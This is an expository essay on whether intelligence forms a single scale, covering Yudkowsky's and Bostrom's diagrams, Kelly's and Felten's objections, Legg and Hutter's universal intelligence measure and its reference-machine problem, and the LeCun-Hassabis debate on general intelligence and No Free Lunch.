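# Is human intelligence an arbitrary point on a single scale of general intelligence?

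## The idea of a single line of intelligence

People often speak of intelligence as a quantity, of which a dog has more than a mouse, a chimpanzee more than a dog, a person more than a chimpanzee, and a great physicist more than most other people. This way of speaking places minds on a line, with humans somewhere between the least and the most intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this the linear model, the assumption that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale.

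The line is usually meant to show general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals or learn many kinds of tasks. This breadth of ability is easy to confuse with the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests in one population. The g factor describes how people differ from one another, so a species whose members all scored exactly alike would show no g factor, even if its members could learn almost anything.

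If minds can be placed on a single line of intelligence that runs well past the best human minds, and evolution merely happened to bring humans to their point on it, then other minds could be as far above people as people are above mice. If there is no such line, "far above" needs some other meaning, or has none. Writers on artificial intelligence have described the idea of a single line most explicitly, and most of the argument over it has been with them.

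### Two versions of the diagram

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, published the best-known version of this idea in *My Childhood Role Model*, a May 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He starts from the everyday scale, which runs from the "village idiot" on the left to Einstein on the right. He calls this scale parochial, because humans deal socially only with other humans. His own line has a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. All four are near the left end, and the line continues to the right.

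Yudkowsky justifies the spacing by anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genes differ in minor ways that he compares to engine tweaks. He argues that the "brain-design-distance" from either of them to a chimpanzee is vastly greater. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". An early commenter on Overcoming Bias noticed that mice have all three brain parts too, so by the same reasoning the mouse should stand next to Einstein. The commenter was right about the argument as stated, because a list of shared parts cannot determine the spacing.

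The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Brundage's (2015) review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in holding that the village idiot is probably closer in intelligence to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually all areas. In a sentence quoted on the website organism.earth, Bostrom goes further and says that, on a less parochial view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds".

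*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes at length a 2015 talk in which Bostrom used the diagram to forecast that artificial intelligence would not stop at the human level. In his forecast, AI starts at zero and reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still. "A few moments later" it has passed the physicist Ed Witten.

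### Four claims in one picture

The diagrams combine four claims. The order claim is that a single ranking covers all minds. The distance claim is that the gaps in this ranking are also meaningful, so there is a fact about whether Einstein is closer to the village idiot than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee. The contingency claim is that humans rank where they do because evolution happened to get that far. The generality claim is that human ability is general rather than a collection of separate skills.

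It is tempting to accept or reject these as a package, but they come apart.

An ordinal scale gives the order of things but no meaningful distances between them. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Diamond scores 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8, but instruments that measure hardness directly find diamond much further above corundum than corundum is above topaz. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Showing that chimpanzees rank above mice and people above chimpanzees would give an ordinal scale of intelligence, but the diagrams require an interval scale.

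Running speed satisfies three of the claims but not the fourth. Tortoises, people and cheetahs can be ranked by speed, the gaps in metres per second are meaningful, and human legs could easily have evolved to be faster or slower. But nobody thinks running is a general ability. The shape of human hands is also contingent, an accident of descent, yet there is no sensible way to rank hands, wings and flippers.

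The generality claim can be true even if the contingency claim is false. Someone whose coins include enough pennies can pay any price in whole pence up to the coins' total, which is impossible without pennies. Anyone who reaches that kind of generality has crossed a real threshold, so their position on the scale is not arbitrary. Human intelligence might have crossed such a threshold. Of the four claims, only the distance claim depends directly on another, because distances along a scale require an order.

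One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose Anna runs faster than Ben, Ben lifts more than Anna, and Carl runs slower and lifts less than either of them. Anna and Ben each dominate Carl, but neither dominates the other. This is a partial order, a ranking in which only some pairs can be ordered. Much of the dispute about the line is over whether minds form a full order, a partial order, or no meaningful order at all.

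A mechanism or skill is domain-specific if it works on one class of problems and domain-general if it works on many. Being good at recognising faces, for example, does not make someone better at arithmetic. Working memory, the capacity to hold a few items in mind at once, is domain-general because it helps with remembering a phone number, following a recipe and planning a chess move. A mind could owe its breadth to a few domain-general mechanisms or to a very large number of domain-specific ones, and we could not tell which from its place on the line.

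### What "arbitrary" could mean

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post quickly noticed the problem with measuring the distance between points. One commenter, Shane, agreed that everyone could accept the order of the points, but asked what the scale was. Einstein could be 20 per cent, three times or ten times smarter than an ordinary person, depending on the scale.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives an invented example in which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200, though it warns that real IQ does not work this way. It keeps Yudkowsky's order but reverses his spacing, with 30 points between the chimpanzee and the village idiot and 140 between the village idiot and Einstein.

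If, for illustration, these numbers counted problems solved per hour, the same performances could also be recorded as time per problem. The chimpanzee would take 120 seconds, the village idiot 60 and Einstein 18. The gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot would then be 60 seconds, larger than the 42 seconds between the village idiot and Einstein, although the second gap is larger when measured in problems per hour.

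Anna Salamon, another commenter on the post, proposed distinguishing two scales. The first measures how much design effort it takes to build a mind. On that scale, chimpanzees and humans are obviously much further apart than any two humans, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. The second measures what a mind can accomplish, and she thought the comparison was much less clear there, particularly if one uses differences instead of ratios. A commenter called Dmytry made a similar point about tasks. If a scale gives most weight to recognising objects and finding one's way, chimpanzees, ordinary people and Einstein all score close together. If it gives most weight to language, chimpanzees fall far behind, and if it gives most weight to theoretical physics, Einstein scores far above ordinary people, who are then close to mice.

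Yudkowsky accepted Salamon's distinction and gave two answers. A sufficiently biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, can produce a gap of any size, so he asked whether a scale that seemed natural from any non-human perspective would favour Einstein so heavily. He also wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments rather than the accomplishments themselves. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum while the other did physics, the second would look far more intelligent in the historical record.

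The asylum example counts against judging intelligence by fame or output. The appeal to a non-human perspective seems weaker, because a chimpanzee's inability to tell Einstein from the village idiot may only reflect what chimpanzees can notice. The diagram is most defensible as a picture of design effort, but on that reading it leaves open how much more Einstein can do than other people. Only measurement can settle that, by establishing the human range, which is the distance in performance between the least and the most able people on a task. Bostrom's train analogy also assumes that the effort human engineers must spend is proportional to the effort evolution spent. He may be right about that, but the diagram isn't evidence for it.

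Someone who calls the human level arbitrary may mean at least three things. The first is that no natural threshold lies there. *Plenty of room above us* (2011), an essay on the prospects of machine intelligence, denies that human capacity is a "natural plateau" and calls it an accidental marker that evolution left where it did because neurons fire slowly and a skull must fit through the birth canal. That explanation also introduces a second, historical meaning, that evolution could have stopped elsewhere. The third is that the human position depends on the unit of measurement, as the commenters found.

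A point can be arbitrary in one of these senses without being arbitrary in the others. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit, so the number is arbitrary, but boiling is still a natural threshold. Evolution could also have stopped by accident near a threshold. Bostrom thinks, in Brundage's paraphrase, that humans are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. If so, evolution could have continued past our level, but we are still just above a threshold, the intelligence needed to build such a community.

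### Kelly's denial and the replies to it

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the idea of a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium. He criticizes Bostrom's graph for treating intelligence like loudness, a single quantity that can always be turned up. Kelly thinks this repeats the old mistake of the evolutionary ladder, which put fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. He argues that there is no such ladder, because every species alive today has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, and that there is no ladder of minds either. He challenges the reader to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale, from least to most intelligent. He says a squirrel remembers the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but is dim in other respects.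 Because intelligence has many dimensions, he concludes, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly's point about evolution supports his argument less than he wants, because equally evolved animals can still be ranked on a trait. Cheetahs, for example, are faster than tortoises. The challenge about the eight animals is stronger and gives some reason to doubt the order claim. But it could show at most that minds form a partial order, in which some comparisons still hold.

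Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this objection in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He takes no side on whether intelligence has many dimensions, but he denies that "smarter" would mean nothing if it did. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is still far better at the position than Felten, because each of them beats him at every one of these skills. This kind of comparison, called dominance, doesn't need a single scale. Kelly's own list of possible minds superior to ours in some way begins with an example, a mind exactly like a human one but faster. It could do everything a person can do, and some of it sooner, so it is hard to see why calling it smarter would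 be meaningless.

One of Kelly's arguments could block dominance. He holds that every design must make trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised minds at their specialities. He points out that two centuries of industry have produced no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task. But a trade-off holds only when material, energy and time are fixed. A professional athlete also trades strength against speed, and still outruns and outlifts most amateurs. Kelly would have to show that no machine could have enough of these resources to match people on every dimension at once. He does not try to, and he ends by allowing that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal metric.

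Felten's reply also has a gap, which one of his readers pointed out. Everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to sort them into types and weigh them against each other. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different one. Humans themselves fail at most possible tasks, such as detecting electrical fields in water or talking to dolphins by echolocation.

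This seems right as an objection to a precise score for every mind, but it still allows some comparisons. The same paper makes one when it describes chess programs and self-driving cars as narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Two minds can be ranked only when every plausible weighting gives the same order. This is again a partial order, but it is more useful than strict dominance because a single odd skill, like the squirrel's memory, no longer prevents a comparison.

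Yudkowsky's later position relies on this looser kind of comparison. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, he and Nate Soares answer the title question with a plain no. They grant that intelligence is complicated and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence is no simple scalar either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Humans reached the moon despite their many limitations, and they argue that a machine could also have limitations and still be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees.

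Kelly and Felten therefore need different things from the original picture. Kelly has to reject even the partial form of the order claim, at least for comparisons between people and any future machine. He also rejects generality, since he thinks human minds are specialised products of evolution that occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds. This is close to the contingency claim, which he seems happy to accept, though he asks in passing why humans could not already be at the maximum. Felten needs to assume only that the human level is not a ceiling on any of the skills that matter. He expects machines to pass people gradually, on one dimension after another, with a long period in which each is better at something.

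Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires contingency in the sense that no barrier lies near the human level, and they support this by pointing to limits that biological brains have and machines lack. It also requires enough generality for "ahead of people" to mean ahead across most of what people do. It does not require a full order of minds or distances between them. Bostrom's image of AI progress as a train requires both, because the train passes the village idiot and Ed Witten within moments of each other only if the two are close together on a scale that also measures how much work it takes to get from one to the other.

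## Formal measures that would rank every mind

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes a formula that would provide both the order and the distances that Bostrom's train metaphor requires. Legg and Hutter compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and found a common core, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. The resulting measure, which they call universal intelligence, gives any agent a single number, whether the agent is a fly, a person or a program.

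### Universal intelligence term by term

An agent, in this theory, is anything that chooses actions based on what it has seen and done so far, such as a program or a person pressing keys. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. Agents always aim for reward, but what earns it depends on the environment, so almost any game or problem can serve as one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

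An agent's performance in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there. The agent with the higher total can change with the number of rounds. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second only 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter did not want the measure to depend on a chosen time limit, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment therefore fixes how much early rewards count relative to late ones, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

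The measure covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a random string of that length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of complexity 20 about one in a million.

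The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum, over all these environments μ, of weight times performance:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights sum to at most 1, and an agent's performance in any environment is also at most 1, so the infinite sum always converges to a number between 0 and 1. That number does not depend on how other agents perform. Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that one can compare any two agents directly "on a single scale". Anyone who accepts the formula gets a complete ranking of agents, as well as distances between them, because the scores are weighted totals of expected reward.

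Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone continues with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this reason for the weights. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't by itself imply that success in simple environments should count for more.

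Some agents are easy to place. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess carries little weight in the measure and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, since it can learn a little in a great many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter are much less certain about people. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses, and they suggest that a person's score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms.

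So the formula gives people a place on the line, but nobody can work out where it is, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The nearest thing to a working test that Legg and Hutter discuss is the C-Test, devised by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, which replaces K with a related measure that also counts running time. Test takers fill in the missing letters in sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j, for example, has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. Legg and Hutter call people's results on the test intuitively reasonable. But test takers only complete patterns and never act on anything, so the test covers a small part of what the formula covers.

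The weights also affect the distance claim. No single complex skill can move the score much, so a great physicist's lead in physics would hardly show. The same weights would also shrink the lead that people have over chimpanzees in any one complex skill, so a small gap between Einstein and the village idiot on this measure may not support Yudkowsky's spacing, which puts the two side by side.

### The choice of reference machine

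A program that takes one instruction in one language may take a page in another, so to define K, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A universal computer can imitate any other, given a suitable translating program, so changing the machine alters K by at most the length of the translator. For a string whose complexity runs to billions of bits, an extra 20 bits make almost no difference. In the formula for intelligence, though, K is an exponent, so 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

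Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change the order in which agents rank. They also describe universal intelligence as free of subjective criteria. These claims are hard to reconcile unless there is a principled way to choose the machine.

A small example shows how much depends on weights. Three agents attempt three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
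|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

With equal weights A ranks above B, but with more weight on the second task B ranks above A, although neither agent has changed. A ranks above B whenever the weight of task 2 is smaller than the weight of task 1 plus a fifth of the weight of task 3. The weights also change the distances between the agents. With equal weights, the gap between B and C is eight times the gap between A and B. With the other weights, the gap is 0.18 between first and second place and 0.22 between second and third, so the three agents are almost evenly spaced.

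C comes last under every positive weighting, because A and B both dominate it. The order of A and B depends on the weights.

### How far a bad choice can go

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how badly an unlucky or hostile choice of reference machine can distort the scores, using a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. If its first action is to go left, there is an environment in which going left first leads to no reward for ever ("hell") and any other first action leads to full reward for ever ("heaven"). Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, the same AIXI scores less than 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores more than 0.999.

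Conversely, they prove that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. This holds even for an agent that does nothing. The machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment where an agent gets no further reward once it departs from the favoured policy. If only the rewards from a fixed number of rounds count, some machine gives every policy the same score.

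Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But their existence means that the formula itself does not rule out absurd rankings, so anyone who uses it needs a reason for preferring some machines to others. It does not make it likely that two sensible machines would produce different rankings of a mouse and a person.

Dominance uses no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other over all computable environments, so it gives no ranking there. Every policy has what they call "buddy environments", which favour it over a rival. Whenever one policy does better than another in some environment, they can construct a buddy environment that waits for the two to act differently, then gives the policy that did worse full reward for ever and the other nothing.

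If we add such an environment to the table as a fourth task, on which C scores 1 and the others score 0, nothing dominates C any more. With four equal weights, C even comes first, with 0.475 against 0.45 for A and 0.425 for B. Felten's comparison between himself and professional centre fielders has the same limit. It works for running, throwing and hitting, but it would fail if the list of skills had to include moving exactly as Ed Felten moves. The mathematics of dominance allows that skill on the list, but nobody would include it because nobody cares about it.

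### Looking for a natural machine

Universal intelligence would come close to what the diagrams need if there were one natural reference machine, or a small family of them that always agreed. Legg and Hutter propose limiting the reference machine's own complexity, for example by allowing it only a few internal states and symbols. They expect that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent machines. They offer no proof, but they report that the order of their simplest examples was not particularly sensitive to the choice of reference machine, which is encouraging.

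The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find a natural weight for every universal machine. As Leike and Hutter describe his method, the machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and each machine's weight is how often it would turn up in the long run. Müller found that no stable set of these frequencies exists.

Another proposal accepts a machine only if short translators connect it with some standard machine in both directions. This would exclude a machine that has suspiciously short programs for bizarre environments. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Their calculations also suggest that some rigged machines would pass the test. By their formula, a machine rigged to favour a given policy whenever that policy's expected reward is above one in a thousand needs a translator of only about ten bits to imitate the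 original machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the original machine, the threshold and the favoured policy, but the policy's description is short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

In 2013, Legg and Joel Veness proposed the more modest restriction of choosing weights that give an agent acting at random a score of exactly one half. This fixes one point on the scale but doesn't determine the order of the other agents.

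Other critics think the main problem is the measure's breadth. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no finite system could do well in so many environments, though Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem assumes equal weights for all environments. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different formula, which gives a single number for the computing capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without specifying the goals. It defends the number as a real physical quantity even if intelligence is not a natural kind. The number may be a real physical quantity, but so are many others that differ between a mouse and a person, and two such formulas need not rank minds in the same order.

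### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the trouble with weights affects every attempt to reduce general intelligence to one quantity. Even after the tasks are sorted and weighted, someone still has to decide how to combine the scores, and that decision can change the ranking. For example, a designer might reasonably want to penalise a system that fails badly at something important, even if it does very well elsewhere. If we judge the three agents in the table by their worst task instead of their average, without changing the weights, B's 0.4 beats A's 0.3.

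They also doubt that the number would measure a single thing. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to count it as part of the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human minds do. If strengths on different tasks are only weakly correlated, any single number loses a lot of information.

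Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the linear model of intelligence with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider artificial intelligence the strangest so far. They expect it to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and to mix insight and surprising errors even within one domain. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects reliably under a huge range of conditions and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They treat a mistake that no person would make as a blind spot, like human susceptibility to optical illusions, whereas on the linear model it puts the system far below people. By the same reasoning, they don't accept a high score on an IQ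 test as evidence that a machine has broad ability.

This builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's earlier criticism of linear accounts of progress in AI, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She argues that machines could become superintelligent without first reaching what she calls strict AGI, which is behaviour indistinguishable from a normal human's on cognitive tasks. On the standard view, they reach strict AGI first and superintelligence soon afterwards. In her view, chatbots already have general intelligence in the loose sense in which dogs and octopuses have it, because they combine material from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. But she calls them savant systems, because they can write ten pages in seconds and yet make up facts in a way that normal adults don't. Designers would have to weaken such a system's best abilities to give it a human profile,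 and they have no reason to. It might instead overcome its deficits and surpass people at everything without ever having had that profile.

Schneider seems right about this, but it is compatible with a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that hikers can take different paths up a mountain, yet all who reach the summit pass the three-quarter mark. They reject the scale for the separate reason that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

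Suppose that A in the table stands for people, and that B is a machine that improves steadily until it scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. B now dominates A, though it never had A's profile. If the second task carries most of the weight, B was ahead before it improved at all. If the tasks count equally, B caught up with A at some point as it improved. So B has passed A on these three tasks, but the date depends on the weights. The interval between passing the village idiot and passing Ed Witten, which Bostrom expects to be very short, also depends on the weights.

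### Partial orders and stated goals

The argument against a single quantity does not rule out a partial order, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's comparison of chess programs with people illustrates. Minds can also be very unlike each other and still be ranked. A's best task is task 1, B's is task 2 and C's is task 3, so their profiles are quite different, but C does worse than both A and B on every task. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a discussion of how alien language models may be, observes that under approaches like Legg and Hutter's, a system can be radically non-human and still comparable with people on dimensions such as reasoning, planning and scientific ability.

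For this reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument does not fully support their prediction that people will keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. A different architecture makes a differently shaped profile likely, but that profile could still be higher than ours at every point, as A's is compared with C's. Whether that happens depends on how capable machines become.

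The buddy environments show that a partial order ranks no mind above any other if every computable task counts, so someone has to decide which tasks to leave out. That takes judgement, but it is much easier than choosing exact weights. People who disagree about whether language matters more than vision can still agree to ignore an environment that punishes any mind that doesn't behave like a mouse.

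The argument also does not rule out a ranking relative to a stated set of goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Naming the goals is not enough to settle the order, since A and B face the same three tasks and still cannot be ranked without weights. But a purpose often supplies the weights too. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs can weight each disease by how many of its patients have it and how much harm a missed case does. These weights give a full order, with distances that are meaningful to the hospital. From its point of view, the ranking is not arbitrary.

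Yudkowsky's diagram needs more than this, because he wanted a scale that would seem natural from any non-human perspective. Researchers have tried to find such a perspective by searching for a natural reference machine, but so far they have failed.

How much this matters depends on which minds are ranked. If agents that did well at one task nearly always did well at the others, most weightings would put them in nearly the same order, and a single number would lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that skills correlate poorly between species and, to some extent, within them. For humans, they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several fairly separate intellectual abilities. Researchers can check this claim about humans against mental test scores.

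## Whether human intelligence is general in principle

If a ranking of minds depends on which tasks count, whether a mind is general probably does too. Two prominent AI researchers argued about this in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". His reason, quoted in Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, was that people are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine" but there are many problems they cannot imagine, so human generality is an illusion.

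Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but held that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense" because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable.

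LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis conceded that people have limited memory and time, but found it amazing that they had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun developed his side in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two claims people make when they call human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can already do many different things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The second is that a person can learn to specialise in any given task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both claims circular, because people who make them define generality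 by the range of human tasks and then find that humans cover it.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player of all time. Computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people call him good without qualification because they share his limitations.

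They are right about the standard, but the example supports the contingency claim better than it supports their denial of generality. It shows that the best human play is not close to a natural ceiling. Generality is about how many things a mind can learn to do, and Carlsen did learn chess. Sullivan reports that many critics of LeCun argue that someone who isn't the best at everything can still be a generalist, especially compared with a calculator. Similarly, a decathlete is a generalist despite losing to specialists in most of the ten events.

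The objection that the argument is circular is harder to answer. If the list includes only tasks people can learn, people will count as general. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore compare human abilities with the space of all possible functions, and they think people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of those functions.

### Counting the functions

A yes-or-no function takes a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns yes or no. For example, a rule for when to carry an umbrella, based on whether it is cloudy, whether it is windy and whether the barometer is falling, is a function of three bits. Three bits have 2^3 = 8 combinations, and a rule gives yes or no for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. For n bits there are 2^n combinations and 2^(2^n) functions, so ten bits allow 2^1024 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

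An agent with k bits of memory can be in at most 2^k states, so it can represent at most 2^k functions. This is not much of a restriction for functions of ten bits, because 1,024 bits are enough to store the complete table of answers for any one of them. But the table doubles in length with each additional input bit. If a brain could store 10^15 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have room for any function of 49 bits, but not for every function of 50.

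LeCun had made a version of this argument years earlier in an interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the visual part of the brain receives a million bits, and it can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible functions of those bits. LeCun put the number of functions at 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of input patterns. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), so the fraction is even smaller.

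The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite mind. A machine with a billion times the memory of the imaginary brain could store any function of 79 bits instead of 49, but still almost none of the functions of a million bits. If generality means covering a noticeable share of all functions, no finite mind could be general, and we could not use the word to distinguish a person from a mouse.

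Most of these functions also have no pattern to find. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) cite a standard result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most one in 512 strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string. For nearly all ten-bit functions, then, the shortest description is about as long as the full table of answers. Failing at such a function means failing to memorise a long random list. People know they are bad at this, so it is a poor example of a problem they cannot imagine.

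LeCun's other examples are more interesting because they involve structure. Physicists describe a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the rest of its molecules' motion as entropy. LeCun suggests that this motion could contain strong regularities that people are not wired to perceive. He also imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. He is sure that the child would never learn to see normally, because the visual cortex has mostly local connections and relies on signals from neighbouring points in the world arriving at neighbouring cells.

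If he is right about the child, human vision is specialised for a world in which nearby things go together, but it doesn't follow that the whole person is. A scientist with recordings from the scrambled nerve could work out which fibres belong side by side, since neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness. She would not see the picture as a sighted person does, but she would have solved the problem her visual cortex could not. Similarly, people cannot perceive radio waves but study them with instruments. There may still be regularities in nature that no human method would ever reveal, but the number of possible functions is not evidence of how many such regularities there are.

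### No Free Lunch

The counting argument is about what a mind can store. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem, which is about what a mind can learn from examples. Its proof is short enough to follow in a small case.

Suppose a forager wants to predict which mushrooms are poisonous from whether they are red and whether they have spots. There are four kinds of mushroom, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. She has found that plain brown, spotted brown and plain red mushrooms are safe. Two rules fit what she has found, "all mushrooms are safe" and "only spotted red ones are poisonous", and they differ only on the kind she has not tried. If all 16 rules were equally likely at the start, the chance that spotted red mushrooms are poisonous is still one half, the same as before she tasted any.

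More data would not help, because the functions that still fit always split evenly over the possible answers to any unseen case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by the same kind of counting. After 1,000 of the 1,024 cases of a ten-bit function, about 16.8 million functions still fit, and exactly half of them output yes for any one of the other 24 cases. Averaged over all functions, no learner does better than chance on unseen cases.

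Learning from earlier problems which kinds of rule to expect does not help either, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed function that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. Each day the creatures face one input, and only those with the right output survive. After three days, every survivor gets those three inputs right. But if all functions were equally common in the first generation, only one in 19 survivors gets a new input right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection can produce creatures that generalise only if the starting population already favours some functions over others.

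### Why real problems are different

The theorem depends on treating all functions as equally likely, which is a very strange assumption about the world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of someone who has seen a blue sky every day for 1,000 years. Under this assumption, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

In optimisation, the task is to find the best point instead of predicting an answer. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, states the exact condition under which all search methods do equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions. The condition is that every way of shuffling a function's values among its inputs gives another function in the set. For example, suppose the task is to find the highest point on a map. Shuffling the heights of a real landscape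 would put mountain tops next to sea bed all over the map. Walking uphill works well in real landscapes but is useless in shuffled ones, and the theorem applies only if each shuffled landscape is as likely as the real one. Igel and Toussaint think the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

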